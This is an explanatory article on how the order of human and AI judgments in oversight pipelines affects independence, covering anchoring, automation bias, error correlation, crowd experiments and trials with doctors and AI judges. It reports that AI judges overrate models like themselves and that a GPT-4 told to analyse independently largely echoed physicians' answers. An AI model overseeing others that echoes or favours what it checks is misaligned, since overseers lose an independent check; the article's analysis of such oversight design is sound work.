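# Ordering human and AI judgments to preserve independence in oversight

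## What an oversight pipeline is and the orders in which judgments can be collected

An *oversight pipeline* is a fixed sequence of steps in which people and AI systems assess cases, such as chatbot answers, medical scans or loan applications, before a decision becomes final. Many pipelines have a person and an AI system assess the same case so that one might catch what the other misses. But whoever judges second may already know the first verdict, and this can change the second verdict. The designer therefore has to decide what information each judge gets and when.

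A company might check its chatbot's answers for factual accuracy. Suppose a user asks what year a bridge opened, and the chatbot answers 1931. An *AI judge*, an AI system that gives a verdict, score or label on a case, checks the answer, and so does a *human reviewer*, a person who assesses the same case. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a working version at Google DeepMind, which checks sentences produced by the company's Gemini models. Its AI judge splits a sentence into separate factual claims, searches the web for evidence on each, picks out quotations, reasons about them and rates the whole sentence. It does this 50 times. The most common rating among the properly formatted runs becomes the verdict, and the share of those runs that agree with it becomes the confidence score. The human reviewers do their own research and choose among labels such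 as "accurate", "unsupported" and "disputed", which the researchers reduce to accurate or inaccurate.

Suppose the AI judge has rated the 1931 answer sound, with 90 per cent confidence. If the reviewer records a verdict before seeing that rating, the verdict is a *blind judgment*, one that its maker records before seeing the other party's. Blindness depends on what the reviewer has seen, so the reviewer still judges blind if the AI judge ran hours earlier, as long as the screen hides the result. The verdict also has to be recorded, because a reviewer who has formed a view without writing it down can change it after seeing the AI's verdict, and nobody, perhaps not even the reviewer, will know that it changed.

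### Two switches

Two yes-or-no settings describe most pipelines, which gives four combinations. The first is whether the human reviewer sees the AI's verdict before judging. The second is whether the AI judge sees the reviewer's verdict before judging, where "sees" means only that the verdict is part of its input.

| Reviewer sees the AI's verdict first? | AI judge sees the reviewer's verdict first? | Resulting order | In the bridge case |
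|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Mutually blind order; also the start of a human-first order, if the reviewer may later look and revise | Each records a verdict on "1931" and software compares the two |
| Yes | No | AI-visible order | "Sound, 90%" stands beside the answer when the reviewer opens it |
| No | Yes | Human-first order in which the AI is not blind | The reviewer writes "unsound", and that word goes to the AI judge along with the answer |
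| Yes | Yes | Joint work, with no blind judgment | Reviewer and AI judge exchange drafts in a chat until a verdict emerges |

In the *AI-visible order*, the reviewer sees the AI's verdict from the start and decides whether to accept it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calls this the AI-as-advisor approach and describes it as the dominant way of pairing predictive AI with human experts. It is appealing because the reviewer can go straight to the AI's finding and the company pays for one careful review instead of two. The drawback is that the reviewer has to judge both the answer and the advice.

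In the *human-first order*, the reviewer must record a verdict before seeing the AI's and may then revise it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) sets out a detailed protocol for accountants, in which the proposed interface hides the AI panel until the professional has entered an estimate, the main evidence behind it and a confidence level from 0 to 100 per cent. Recording the first answer also lets the organisation count how often people abandon their own answer when the AI's differs, as *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) points out. In some versions the reveal is optional. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) includes a pattern in which the person solves the case and turns to the AI only when unsure.

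In the *mutually blind order*, the human and the AI both record a judgment before either sees the other's. The human-first order starts the same way if the AI judge runs without the reviewer's verdict, but after the reveal the same reviewer reconsiders and has the last word. A mutually blind pipeline can instead leave both verdicts as they are and hand any conflict to a rule or to another person. Berger and colleagues study a design in which a verdict stands if the human and the AI agree, and a second human acts as a *tie-breaker*, deciding the case if they disagree. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, includes a documented tie-breaker process in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026).

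In the remaining setting, which designers tend to overlook, the AI receives the human's verdict. Discussions of influence usually focus on the person, but the verdict can also influence the AI, because a language model's output depends on everything in its input. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that used this arrangement in one arm. Physicians first worked through a case with ordinary reference tools, then pasted the case and their own answers into a customised version of GPT-4. The model had standing instructions to complete an independent analysis before considering the physician's input. This is a weaker safeguard than withholding the answers, because they were already in the model's input when it began its analysis. The same arrangement arises informally whenever a reviewer types "I think this date is wrong, do you agree?"

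Different fields use different names for these arrangements, and some of the names are misleading. Experimenters often write of a one-step workflow (AI-visible) and a two-step workflow (human-first), as *Who Goes First?* (2022) does, while *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) uses "AI-first" and "human-first". Radiologists name the role of the AI. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023) uses "concurrent reader" for an AI whose results are available while the radiologist interprets the scan, and "second reader" for one that the radiologist switches on after reading it. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* (Fujioka, Tsukada and colleagues, 2024) describes a "first reader" as an AI that analyses the images and marks candidates for the radiologist to work from. This mode is closer to a filter than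 to a pair of judgments, because the radiologist may never judge what the AI leaves unmarked.

AI safety researchers draw yet another distinction. Jain and colleagues distinguish "rater assistance", in which the human has an AI helper while rating, from "hybridization", which combines the ratings of humans and AIs that worked in isolation. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms by timing, so that assistance comes before the human judgment is collected and hybridisation selects between answers already collected. A pipeline can do both under this definition, so calling it "hybrid" does not establish that anyone judged blind.

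### Anchoring, automation bias and reliance

*Anchoring* is the pull of an earlier value or verdict on a later judgment. For example, a reviewer who would have given 1931 a 50 per cent chance of being right says 75 per cent after reading the AI judge's estimate of 90 per cent. An AI judge can also drift towards a human verdict in its input, and reviewers can cling to their own earlier answers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* leaves open whether recording an early estimate reduces harmful reliance on the AI or hardens a mistaken first impression.

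*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, as when the reviewer reads "sound" and closes the case without opening a source. In the European Commission's text, *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act describes it as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. An older definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, distinguishes omission errors from commission errors. A reviewer makes an omission error by missing a problem because the machine missed it, such as a second false claim in the chatbot's answer that the AI judge never flagged. A reviewer makes a commission error by following a wrong output, such as striking out a correct date because the AI judge rejected it.

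Anchoring and automation bias are tendencies in the judge, while over-reliance and under-reliance describe whether the judge wrongly follows or rejects advice. Only someone who knows the right answer can identify these errors. *Over-reliance* means following AI advice that is wrong. For example, the reviewer correctly finds that the bridge opened in 1932, but defers to the AI judge and passes the answer 1931. *Under-reliance* means rejecting AI advice that is right. This happens if the AI judge finds the opening notice from 1932 and marks the answer unsound, but the reviewer passes the answer anyway. A reviewer who checks correct advice and follows it does neither.

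Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a human rater whom the AI has "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. Hiding the AI's verdict while the reviewer judges prevents this deference at that stage, but it also keeps the reviewer from using the AI's correct findings. The choice of whom to believe still has to be made at whichever later step compares the two verdicts.

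### Two kinds of independence

People who recommend blind judgments usually say that blinding keeps the judges independent, which can mean two things. *Independence of procedure* means that neither judge saw the other's verdict. *Independence of errors* means that one judge is no more or less likely to be wrong on a case when the other is wrong on it. The usual measure of how far judges fall short of independent errors is *error correlation*, the degree to which they err in the same direction on the same cases. The lower it is, the more useful a second judgment is.

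A pipeline can have the first kind of independence without the second. Suppose the AI judge and the reviewer search separately, both find a popular web page that gives the wrong year for the bridge, and both record "sound". Neither influenced the other, but both are wrong because they relied on the same page.

Engineers met this problem long before language models. One method of making software reliable has several teams write the same program separately, then runs all the versions and takes the majority output. It assumes that the versions will fail independently. Knight and Leveson challenged that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), arguing that people working alone on a difficult intellectual problem tend to make the same mistakes because some parts of the problem are harder than others. They tested 27 programs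 written by students who had been told not to discuss the work, and found shared failures. Their paper also mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) apply this argument to doctors and language models in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*. They write that a second reasoner reduces error only to the extent that it fails differently from the first. They sort cases into four groups: both right, only the model wrong, only the clinician wrong, and both wrong. Two models with the same overall accuracy can differ completely in the last group, since one may fail on the same cases as clinicians while the other gets those cases right. There is reason to expect clinicians and models to fail somewhat differently, because fatigue does not affect a model and people do not usually invent references.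 But a model trained largely on human text may also have absorbed the habits of thought that mislead people.

Ordering secures only procedural independence, meaning that neither verdict influences the other. The two judges' errors can still be correlated because the judges share sources or training material, or because some cases are difficult for both. Procedural independence is still useful, because if a reviewer and an AI judge fail on different cases when they work apart, that advantage shrinks once either starts to adopt the other's mistakes. A blind order can preserve such a difference, but creating one requires other measures, such as choosing a different kind of judge or giving the two judges different evidence.

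### What the second judgment is for

A company might want a second judgment on the bridge answer to get a better answer, catch the AI judge's errors, produce labels for training or testing an AI system, or have someone take responsibility for the result. The best order depends on which of these the company wants.

Getting a more accurate answer and catching AI errors are different aims, though designers often treat them as the same. Suppose an AI judge is right about 80 of 100 chatbot answers. A reviewer who doesn't see the AI's verdicts is right about 60 of those 80 and about 12 of the 20 that the AI judge got wrong, for a total of 72. With the verdicts on screen, the same reviewer is right about 74 of the 80 and 6 of the 20, for a total of 80. Seeing the verdicts makes the reviewer more accurate overall, but no more accurate than the AI judge alone, and halves the number of AI errors the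 reviewer catches.

Shi and colleagues express this with two conditional accuracies. Write *q*₁ for the reviewer's accuracy on cases the AI gets right and *q*₀ for the reviewer's accuracy on cases the AI gets wrong. Then

overall human accuracy = *q*₁ × P(AI right) + *q*₀ × P(AI wrong).

In the example, seeing the AI's verdicts raises *q*₁ from 0.75 to 0.925 and cuts *q*₀ from 0.6 to 0.3. Because the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong, the reviewer's correct answers rise from 72 to 80. That is an improvement if the reviewer's verdict is final. If the reviewer is there to check the AI, *q*₀ matters most, and it has fallen. An order that makes the last judge more accurate therefore doesn't necessarily make the two judgments more useful together. However, blind review leaves more disagreements for someone to resolve. With only two possible verdicts, the blind reviewer and the AI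 disagree on 32 answers, compared with 12 when the reviewer sees the AI's verdicts first.

AI developers use human ratings as labels to train models and to test AI judges. A rating from a reviewer who saw the AI's verdict may be partly a copy of it. If so, testing the AI judge against that rating overstates the judge's accuracy, because the test partly measures the AI's agreement with itself. Blind labels avoid the copying, but when they agree, the label may be correct or the judges may share a bias. *JABER* (2026), a method of quality control for labels by humans and AIs, keeps both explanations open as judgments come in.

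A company may also need a human decision so that someone is responsible for it, even where the AI judge is more accurate. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can bear legal and ethical accountability. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list accountability as only one of several roles for the human, along with corrective, dignitary, friction and "warm body" roles. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats a process with a human operator as equivalent to an automated one if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. An AI-visible order can satisfy a rule that a person must decide without recording whether the person did. A human-first order at least records the reviewer's own verdict, dated before the AI's judgment is revealed.

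## How much independence is worth: the arithmetic and the crowd experiments

A company that combines two judgments loses accuracy when one judge relies on the other, and simple algebra gives the size of the loss. Suppose an AI judge and a human reviewer each score a chatbot's answers for quality from 0 to 100, and the company averages the two scores. Neither judge is too harsh or too generous overall, but each typically misses the right score by 10 points. The 10 points is a standard deviation, meaning the square root of the average squared error (the variance).

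### Averaging two scores

Write *s* for each judge's typical error and *r* for the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both judges always miss by the same amount in the same direction. The error of the average is half the sum of the two errors, so its variance is

(*s*² + *s*² + 2*rs*²) / 4 = *s*²(1 + *r*) / 2.

With *s* = 10 and independent errors, the variance of the average is 50 and its typical error is about 7.1. The typical error rises to 8.7 at *r* = 0.5 and to 10 at *r* = 1, where the second score the company paid for adds nothing.

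Now suppose the reviewer sees the AI's score first and moves a fraction *w* of the way towards it. With *w* = 0.4, a reviewer who would have given 60 and sees an 80 gives 68. The reviewer's error becomes a blend, 60 per cent the reviewer's own and 40 per cent the AI's. If the two errors were independent to begin with, the blend has a variance of

*s*²[(1 − *w*)² + *w*²] = 100 × (0.36 + 0.16) = 52,

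so the reviewer's typical error falls from 10 to about 7.2. The company's average gets worse, however. It now gives the AI's original score 70 per cent of the weight and the reviewer's 30 per cent, and its variance is

*s*²(1 + *w*²) / 2 = 100 × 1.16 / 2 = 58.

The typical error of the average therefore rises from about 7.1 to 7.6.

| How far the reviewer moves (*w*) | Reviewer's own error | Correlation with the AI's error | Error of the average |
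|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind) | 10 | 0 | 7.1 |
| 0.4 | 7.2 | 0.55 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 0.71 | 7.9 |
| 1 (copies the AI) | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Seeing the AI's score makes the reviewer's score more accurate but the combined score less accurate, because the company counts the AI's score twice, once directly and once inside the reviewer's score. The harm arises only if the company combines the two. A reviewer who moves exactly halfway toward the AI's score has already averaged two independent scores, so a company that takes the reviewer's score as final loses no accuracy. If it averages that score with the AI's again, the error rises to 7.9.

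The example assumes two equally accurate judges. If the AI's typical error were 5 points and the reviewer's 10, the average of two blind scores would have an error of 5.6. Letting the reviewer move 40 per cent of the way towards the AI's score would cut that to 4.6, because the more accurate judge's score would then count for more. The company could reduce the error to 4.5 with blind scores by giving the AI's score 80 per cent of the weight, but it would have to know how accurate each judge is.

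How far people move depends partly on where they think the advice comes from. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, ran three online experiments with about 1,500 people, who estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw some advice and answered again. Their measure, "weight on advice", is the *w* of the example. A label attributed the advice either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, where the advice was always the true number, *w* was about 0.11 higher for the algorithm, and the gap widened by 0.04 on hard photographs. Participants gave less weight to advice that was twice the true number, and this reduction was larger for the algorithm than for the crowd. Even so, a reviewer may defer most to an AI judge on difficult cases, where the company most needs a second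 opinion.

### What agreement is worth

Many pipelines produce yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores, and copying makes agreement between those verdicts less informative. If an AI judge and a reviewer are each right on 80 of 100 answers, with independent errors, both are right on 64 answers (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2). They agree on 68 answers and are right on 64 of those, or 94 per cent. If the reviewer instead copies the AI on a random half of the answers and judges the other half blind, they agree on an average of 84 answers and are right on 72 of those, or 86 per cent.

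| Per 100 answers | Reviewer judges all blind | Reviewer copies the AI on half |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 80 | 80 |
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
| They agree | 68 | 84 |
| Right when they agree | 94% | 86% |
| AI errors the reviewer flags | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The reviewer's own accuracy stays at 80 per cent, because the AI that the reviewer copies is right just as often. An audit of the reviewer alone would find nothing wrong, and a manager might take the higher rate of agreement as a sign of quality. But the number of answers that both judges get wrong has tripled, from 4 to 12, and the reviewer flags half as many of the AI's errors. The company saves some work because it has 16 fewer disagreements to settle, but the reviewer would have been right in 8 of them.

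Real reviewers don't copy at random. A reviewer who copies only when unsure, and is unsure mostly when wrong, would lose fewer good objections than this example suggests. Experiments can show how people actually respond to other people's answers.

### People who see each other's estimates

The "wisdom of the crowd" is the tendency of an average of many estimates to be closer to the truth than most of the individual estimates. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how this effect changes when people learn each other's answers. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle, answered every question five times, and was paid only for accuracy. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average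 for two of the questions, everyone's answers for another two, and nothing for the remaining two.

Students who saw other people's answers converged, but the group's average did not get significantly closer to the truth. Their answers also shifted so that the truth lay further from the middle of the group, and an outsider had to include about one more person's answer on each side to capture it. The students grew more confident even though the group was no more accurate.

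An identity called the diversity prediction theorem connects these results. With all errors squared, it states that

error of the group's average = average error of the individuals − diversity,

where diversity is the spread of the estimates around their own average. The two-judge example obeys it. With blind scores, the error of the average is 100 − 50 = 50. After the reviewer has moved 40 per cent of the way towards the AI, it is 76 − 18 = 58. The judges' individual errors have fallen by 24 on average, but diversity has fallen by 32.

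Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, pointed out that exchanging information had made individual students in the Zurich data more accurate. The original team replied in *Reply to Farrell* (Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues, 2011) that the theorem predicts this, because individual error must fall if diversity falls while the group's error stays the same. They were worried about how useful the group is to an outside decision-maker, who consults a panel of confident experts and assumes that the truth lies within their range.

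The group's average did not get worse in the Lorenz paper, despite its title, and the two-judge arithmetic shows why. If two judges record scores of 60 and 80 and each then moves 40 per cent of the way towards the other, their scores become 68 and 72, and the average is still 70. Double counting occurs when only one judge moves, as in an AI-visible order.

### Judging in sequence

When people vote in turn, earlier voters can also influence later ones, but not the reverse. Frey and van de Rijt studied this in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2020). According to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a summary from van de Rijt's university, EUI, their laboratory groups had 10 to 14 members, who each answered 30 questions with two possible answers. In one condition people could see how many earlier voters had chosen each answer,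 and in the other they could not.

On the 25 questions that most people got right on their own, the majority was right 179 times out of 200 in groups that voted blind, compared with 160 in groups that saw the tally. As in the arithmetic, seeing the tally made individual votes more accurate but the combined judgment less accurate.

Frey and van de Rijt attribute the loss to early mistakes that spread down the line. Economists call the extreme form an *information cascade*, in which the earlier verdicts outweigh whatever the next judge knows privately. For example, reviewers who would each be right 80 per cent of the time alone might announce their verdicts in turn. If the first two call an answer sound, a third whose own research points the other way has one piece of evidence against two of equal strength, and sensibly goes along with them. Everyone after that does the same, so their verdicts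 add no information. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third reviewer starts afresh, assuming that reviewers follow their own research when the evidence is evenly balanced. The line goes wrong whenever the pair that starts the cascade is wrong. Out of 100 pairs, 68 would agree and 4 of those would be wrong, an error rate of about 6 per cent. Eleven reviewers judging blind would reach a wrong majority in only about 1.2 per cent of cases. A line of eleven is no more reliable than two blind judges who agree, because its verdict rests on only two independent judgments.

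People in experiments are less consistent than these imaginary reviewers, so a cascade among them can break. In a second experiment, Frey and van de Rijt ran online groups of 100 people. Early mistakes on easy questions eventually disappeared, but on difficult questions a wrong majority showed no tendency to correct itself. They explain this with a model in which earlier votes influence new voters. If that influence is fairly strong, a question that 40 per cent of people get wrong alone can settle into either of two stable states. Nearly everyone answers correctly in one, while in the other only about 19 per cent do and new voters keep joining the wrong side.

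The results reversed on the hardest questions, where most people were wrong when they answered alone. Independence protects a majority only when people are more often right than wrong on their own. On the five such questions in the laboratory, 57.5 per cent of majorities were right with the tally visible and 35 per cent without it, though chance could plausibly explain that gap in so small a sample. In the online groups of 100, the figures were 30 and 9 per cent, a much clearer difference. The researchers suggest that a few early correct votes may prompt others to notice what leads to the right answer.

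In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2020), Zhi Da and Xing Huang found the same split between individual and group accuracy outside the laboratory, on Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. They report that users who viewed more public information on the site made better forecasts, but that the consensus became less accurate because it contained less of what each user privately knew. When the site restricted that information for randomly selected stocks and users, the consensus improved. The site later switched to blind forecasting.

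### When exchange improves the average

Some experiments have found that letting people influence one another can improve both the group's answer and their own. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, describes one that he ran with Devon Brackbill. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food or the number of sweets in a jar. Most took part in networks of 40. Each person answered alone, then revised twice, each time after seeing the average answer of their contacts. In some networks everyone had the same number of contacts, and in others one randomly chosen person had far more than the rest. A control group revised twice without seeing anyone's answers.

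In the equal networks, the spread of answers shrank by 43 per cent, much as it had in Zurich, and individual error fell by 23 per cent. But the error of the group's mean also fell, by 10 per cent, and the error of its median by 12 per cent. The control groups' means and medians did not improve, so answering the question a second and third time cannot explain the gain.

Becker's explanation is that people who started closer to the truth revised less, so others moved towards them more than the reverse, and the final average gave extra weight to the better estimates. The networks in which accurate people revised least also improved the most. In the example of unequal judges, the reviewer's movement towards a more accurate AI improved the average in the same way. The two experiments disagree less than their titles suggest, because Lorenz and colleagues had themselves noted a slight fall in the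 group's error, and Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a gain of this kind.

Networks with a central person showed no reliable improvement. The group moved towards that person's first answer, so the average improved if that answer pulled it towards the truth and worsened if it pulled it away. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls this centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of the crowd. An AI judge is in the same central position if every reviewer sees its verdict. If it is more accurate than the reviewers, it will usually move them in the right direction, but when it is wrong, it moves them all in the wrong direction at once.

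Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, show that a central voice can sometimes help even when it belongs to nobody special. They write the group's final answer as

*ω* × (the central person's first estimate) + (1 − *ω*) × (the average of all first estimates),

where *ω* runs from 0, when everyone has equal influence, to 1, when one person dictates the answer. The average in the two-judge example has the same form, with the AI in the centre and *ω* equal to *w*. A few wild guesses can ruin a plain average, and a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to be one of the wild guessers. Reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 participants, Almaatouq and colleagues found that centralised influence reduced the group's error when the first estimates had many extreme values and increased it when they did not.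 A simulation in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had pointed the same way, with the diversity and accuracy of the starting estimates deciding whether influence helps. Scores from 0 to 100 leave little room for wild guesses, so this argument for a central voice is weaker in most oversight work than it is for questions like the number of murders in Switzerland.

All these groups exchanged numbers or votes, but Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let people talk in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*. A speaker at a public event asked 5,180 people eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and everyone first wrote down an answer alone. The audience then formed groups of five, which had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again. The average of four groups' answers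 had 49.2 per cent less error than the average of the 1,400 individual first answers from groups with complete data. On the four questions the groups had not discussed, second answers improved the crowd's accuracy by less than 3 per cent.

The groups seem to have done more than average their members' numbers. Their answers were more accurate than those produced by any of seven simple rules for combining the first estimates, including the median and a rule that favours confident people. When Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together. People who hear an argument can check the reasoning before changing their minds, which they can't do when they hear only a number.

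The groups also stayed independent of one another. Discussion narrowed the range of opinion within each group but widened the differences between groups, so the errors of different groups could still cancel out. One group's answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first answers, and the advantage appeared only when the researchers averaged three or more groups. A reviewer discussing a case with one AI judge is like one of these groups, so this experiment gives no reason to expect the pair to be more accurate than the average of two blind judgments.

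The main difference between the harmful results and the helpful ones is whether people committed to an answer before the influence began. In the experiments of Becker and of Navajas and colleagues, everyone gave their own answer before others could influence it. In Frey and van de Rijt's sequences, later voters who followed the tally never contributed what they knew. Committing first isn't enough if one source then dominates, as in Becker's centralised networks, unless that source is better than the people it influences. If the human judges first, the reviewer has committed to an answer but still faces a single source, the AI, that doesn't revise its own answer in response.

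### Errors that judges share without seeing each other

The worked examples started from independent errors, but *r* is often above zero even for blind judges. The variance formula extends to *n* equally accurate judges, whose average has a variance of

*s*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

As *n* grows, this approaches *rs*² instead of zero. With *s* = 10 and *r* = 0.5, the average of an unlimited number of judges would still have a typical error of 7.1, the same as the average of two independent judges.

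Shared evidence is one source of this correlation. If half the variance in each judge's errors comes from documents that both have read, and the other half is particular to each judge, then *r* is 0.5. Two such judges have an average with a typical error of 8.7 even when both judge blind. That is worse than the 7.6 from the reviewer who had seen the AI's score but whose own errors were independent. Blinding also achieves less when judges already fail alike. If the reviewer moves a fraction *w* towards the AI, the variance of the average becomes

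*s*²[1 + *r* + *w*²(1 − *r*)] / 2,

and the last term, which is the cost of exposure, shrinks as *r* rises. With *r* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.4, exposure raises the error only from 8.7 to 8.9. A company in this position may gain more from giving the reviewer different documents than from hiding the AI's score.

Language models often make the same errors, perhaps because they learn from much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared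 more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and if the pattern has continued, today's stronger models may share more errors still.

The same researchers had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and compared a sample of the ratings with their own. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. With that correlation and *s* = 10 in the formula, adding a second model would reduce the typical error only from 10 to 9.1. The 0.65 is probably an overestimate, because some of the correlation may come from quirks in the human ratings that make all the models appear wrong in the same way.

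Shared errors matter most when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues had some models judge other models' answers and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The overrating was often greater for models from the judge's own company. When a chatbot and its AI judge come from the same developer, the judge may be least able to detect the errors that most need catching, whatever order the company uses for human and AI judgments.

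These figures compare models only with other models, so they don't give *r* for a person and a model. Wenger and Kenett (2025), whom Kim and colleagues cite, found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's responses did. This suggests, indirectly, that a person would add more variety to a panel of models than another model would. But creative tasks have no right answers, and people whose ideas vary more may not also vary more in their errors.

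People might also come to share errors by learning from the same AI. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, tested this in two field experiments with medical novices who diagnosed lung cancer from CT scans. In the first, novices with no AI input were 68 per cent accurate, those who had it only during training were 71 per cent accurate, those who had it only during diagnosis were 75 per cent accurate, and those who had it at both stages were 81 per cent accurate.

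The researchers then simulated committees in which two novices judged each scan and a third decided if they disagreed. They compared each committee's accuracy with what it would have been if the members' errors had been independent. The shortfall was 0.06 for novices who had never used the AI, so people with similar backgrounds already tended to make the same errors. It was 0.07 for those who had the AI only in training, and 0.02 for both groups that had it during diagnosis. In the second experiment, novices judged 15 cases without AI. The shortfall was 0.03 for those who had used it on the previous 15 cases, and 0.06 for both the control group and a group that had trained with a reduced version of the AI's input.

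Training with the same AI barely changed these novices' shared errors, and using it on cases reduced them. He and colleagues suggest that working through cases with the AI helped people refine their own rules for reading scans. That explanation is tentative, and the experiments covered only novices, one AI system and a short period. The shortfall also measures errors that people share with each other, whereas a company checking an AI needs to know how often people share the AI's errors. Novices who had the AI during diagnosis accepted about a third of its wrong verdicts, whether or not they had trained with it.

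## Collecting the AI's judgment before it sees the human's

An AI judge can also copy a person, and in the two-score example this makes the company's average lose as much accuracy as when a person copies the AI. A randomised trial with doctors suggests that this happens easily, even when the AI is told to work independently.

### A trial of AI-first and human-first diagnosis

Everett and colleagues ran a trial in which some physicians pasted their own answers into a customised GPT-4, and published the full results in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. They recruited 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and gave each an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians weighed the evidence for and against several diagnoses, chose a final one and listed up to three next steps. Other physicians marked the answers without knowing who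 or what had produced them.

In the AI-first arm, 27 physicians gave the case to the AI and could read its analysis before writing anything. In the human-first arm, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google, then consulted the AI and kept or revised their answers.

The physicians in the human-first arm averaged 75 per cent before they consulted the AI and 82 per cent afterwards. Those in the AI-first arm averaged 85 per cent. Both groups clearly did better with the AI than physicians did with ordinary resources, but the 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points. Neither order made the physicians more accurate than the AI working alone, which averaged 87 per cent.

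The AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher than the human-first physicians (confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions. The two groups scored about the same on weighing the evidence. The 8.9-point difference comes from one of several secondary comparisons in a trial that the researchers describe as exploratory, so it should be replicated before a hospital builds a pipeline on it. The AI-first physicians were also a little faster, averaging 631 seconds per case against 688. That difference was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, which raised the human-first average to 723 seconds.

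The transcripts suggested that the AI had not always followed its instruction to analyse each case independently first. The team therefore took 29 encounters from each arm, all from the same two cases, and counted how many of a physician's three initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list of five. All three appeared in 48 per cent of the human-first sample and 3 per cent of the AI-first sample. The AI in the AI-first arm had seen no physician's answers, and the researchers compared its lists with answers from the human-first arm, so the 3 per cent is a baseline for coincidental overlap. For next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 per cent.

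The sample of 58 is small and was examined after the trial had ended, but the difference between 14 complete matches and 1 is large. More overlap doesn't necessarily mean worse advice, and the researchers did not score the AI's own lists in the human-first arm. But it does mean that many physicians who asked the AI for a second opinion received a repeat of their own.

In the AI-first arm, the physician saw the AI's answer before giving their own. In the human-first arm, the physician first answered blind, but the AI then saw that answer before giving its own. The trial didn't test having both answer blind, or a human-first order with a blind AI. Physicians in the human-first arm may have scored lower because they stuck to their own answers, because the AI repeated those answers to them, or both. The 8.9-point result is therefore weak evidence against asking people to commit first.

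### Earlier scores left in the prompt

Software can also pass an earlier verdict to an AI judge. A company's system might reject a chatbot answer with a score of 2 out of 5, have the chatbot rewrite it, and send the new version to the AI judge with the old score still attached. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such leftover scores in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were of moderate to good quality and included five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five factual answers.

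The prompt came in three versions:

- the task, the text and the marking criteria alone;
- the same, with a note that the text was a revision;
- the same, with the note, an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random from 0 to 3.99.

The text never changed, so an independent judge would have given the same average score each time. The team ran every combination 100 times at each of four randomness settings and collected 185,271 valid evaluations.

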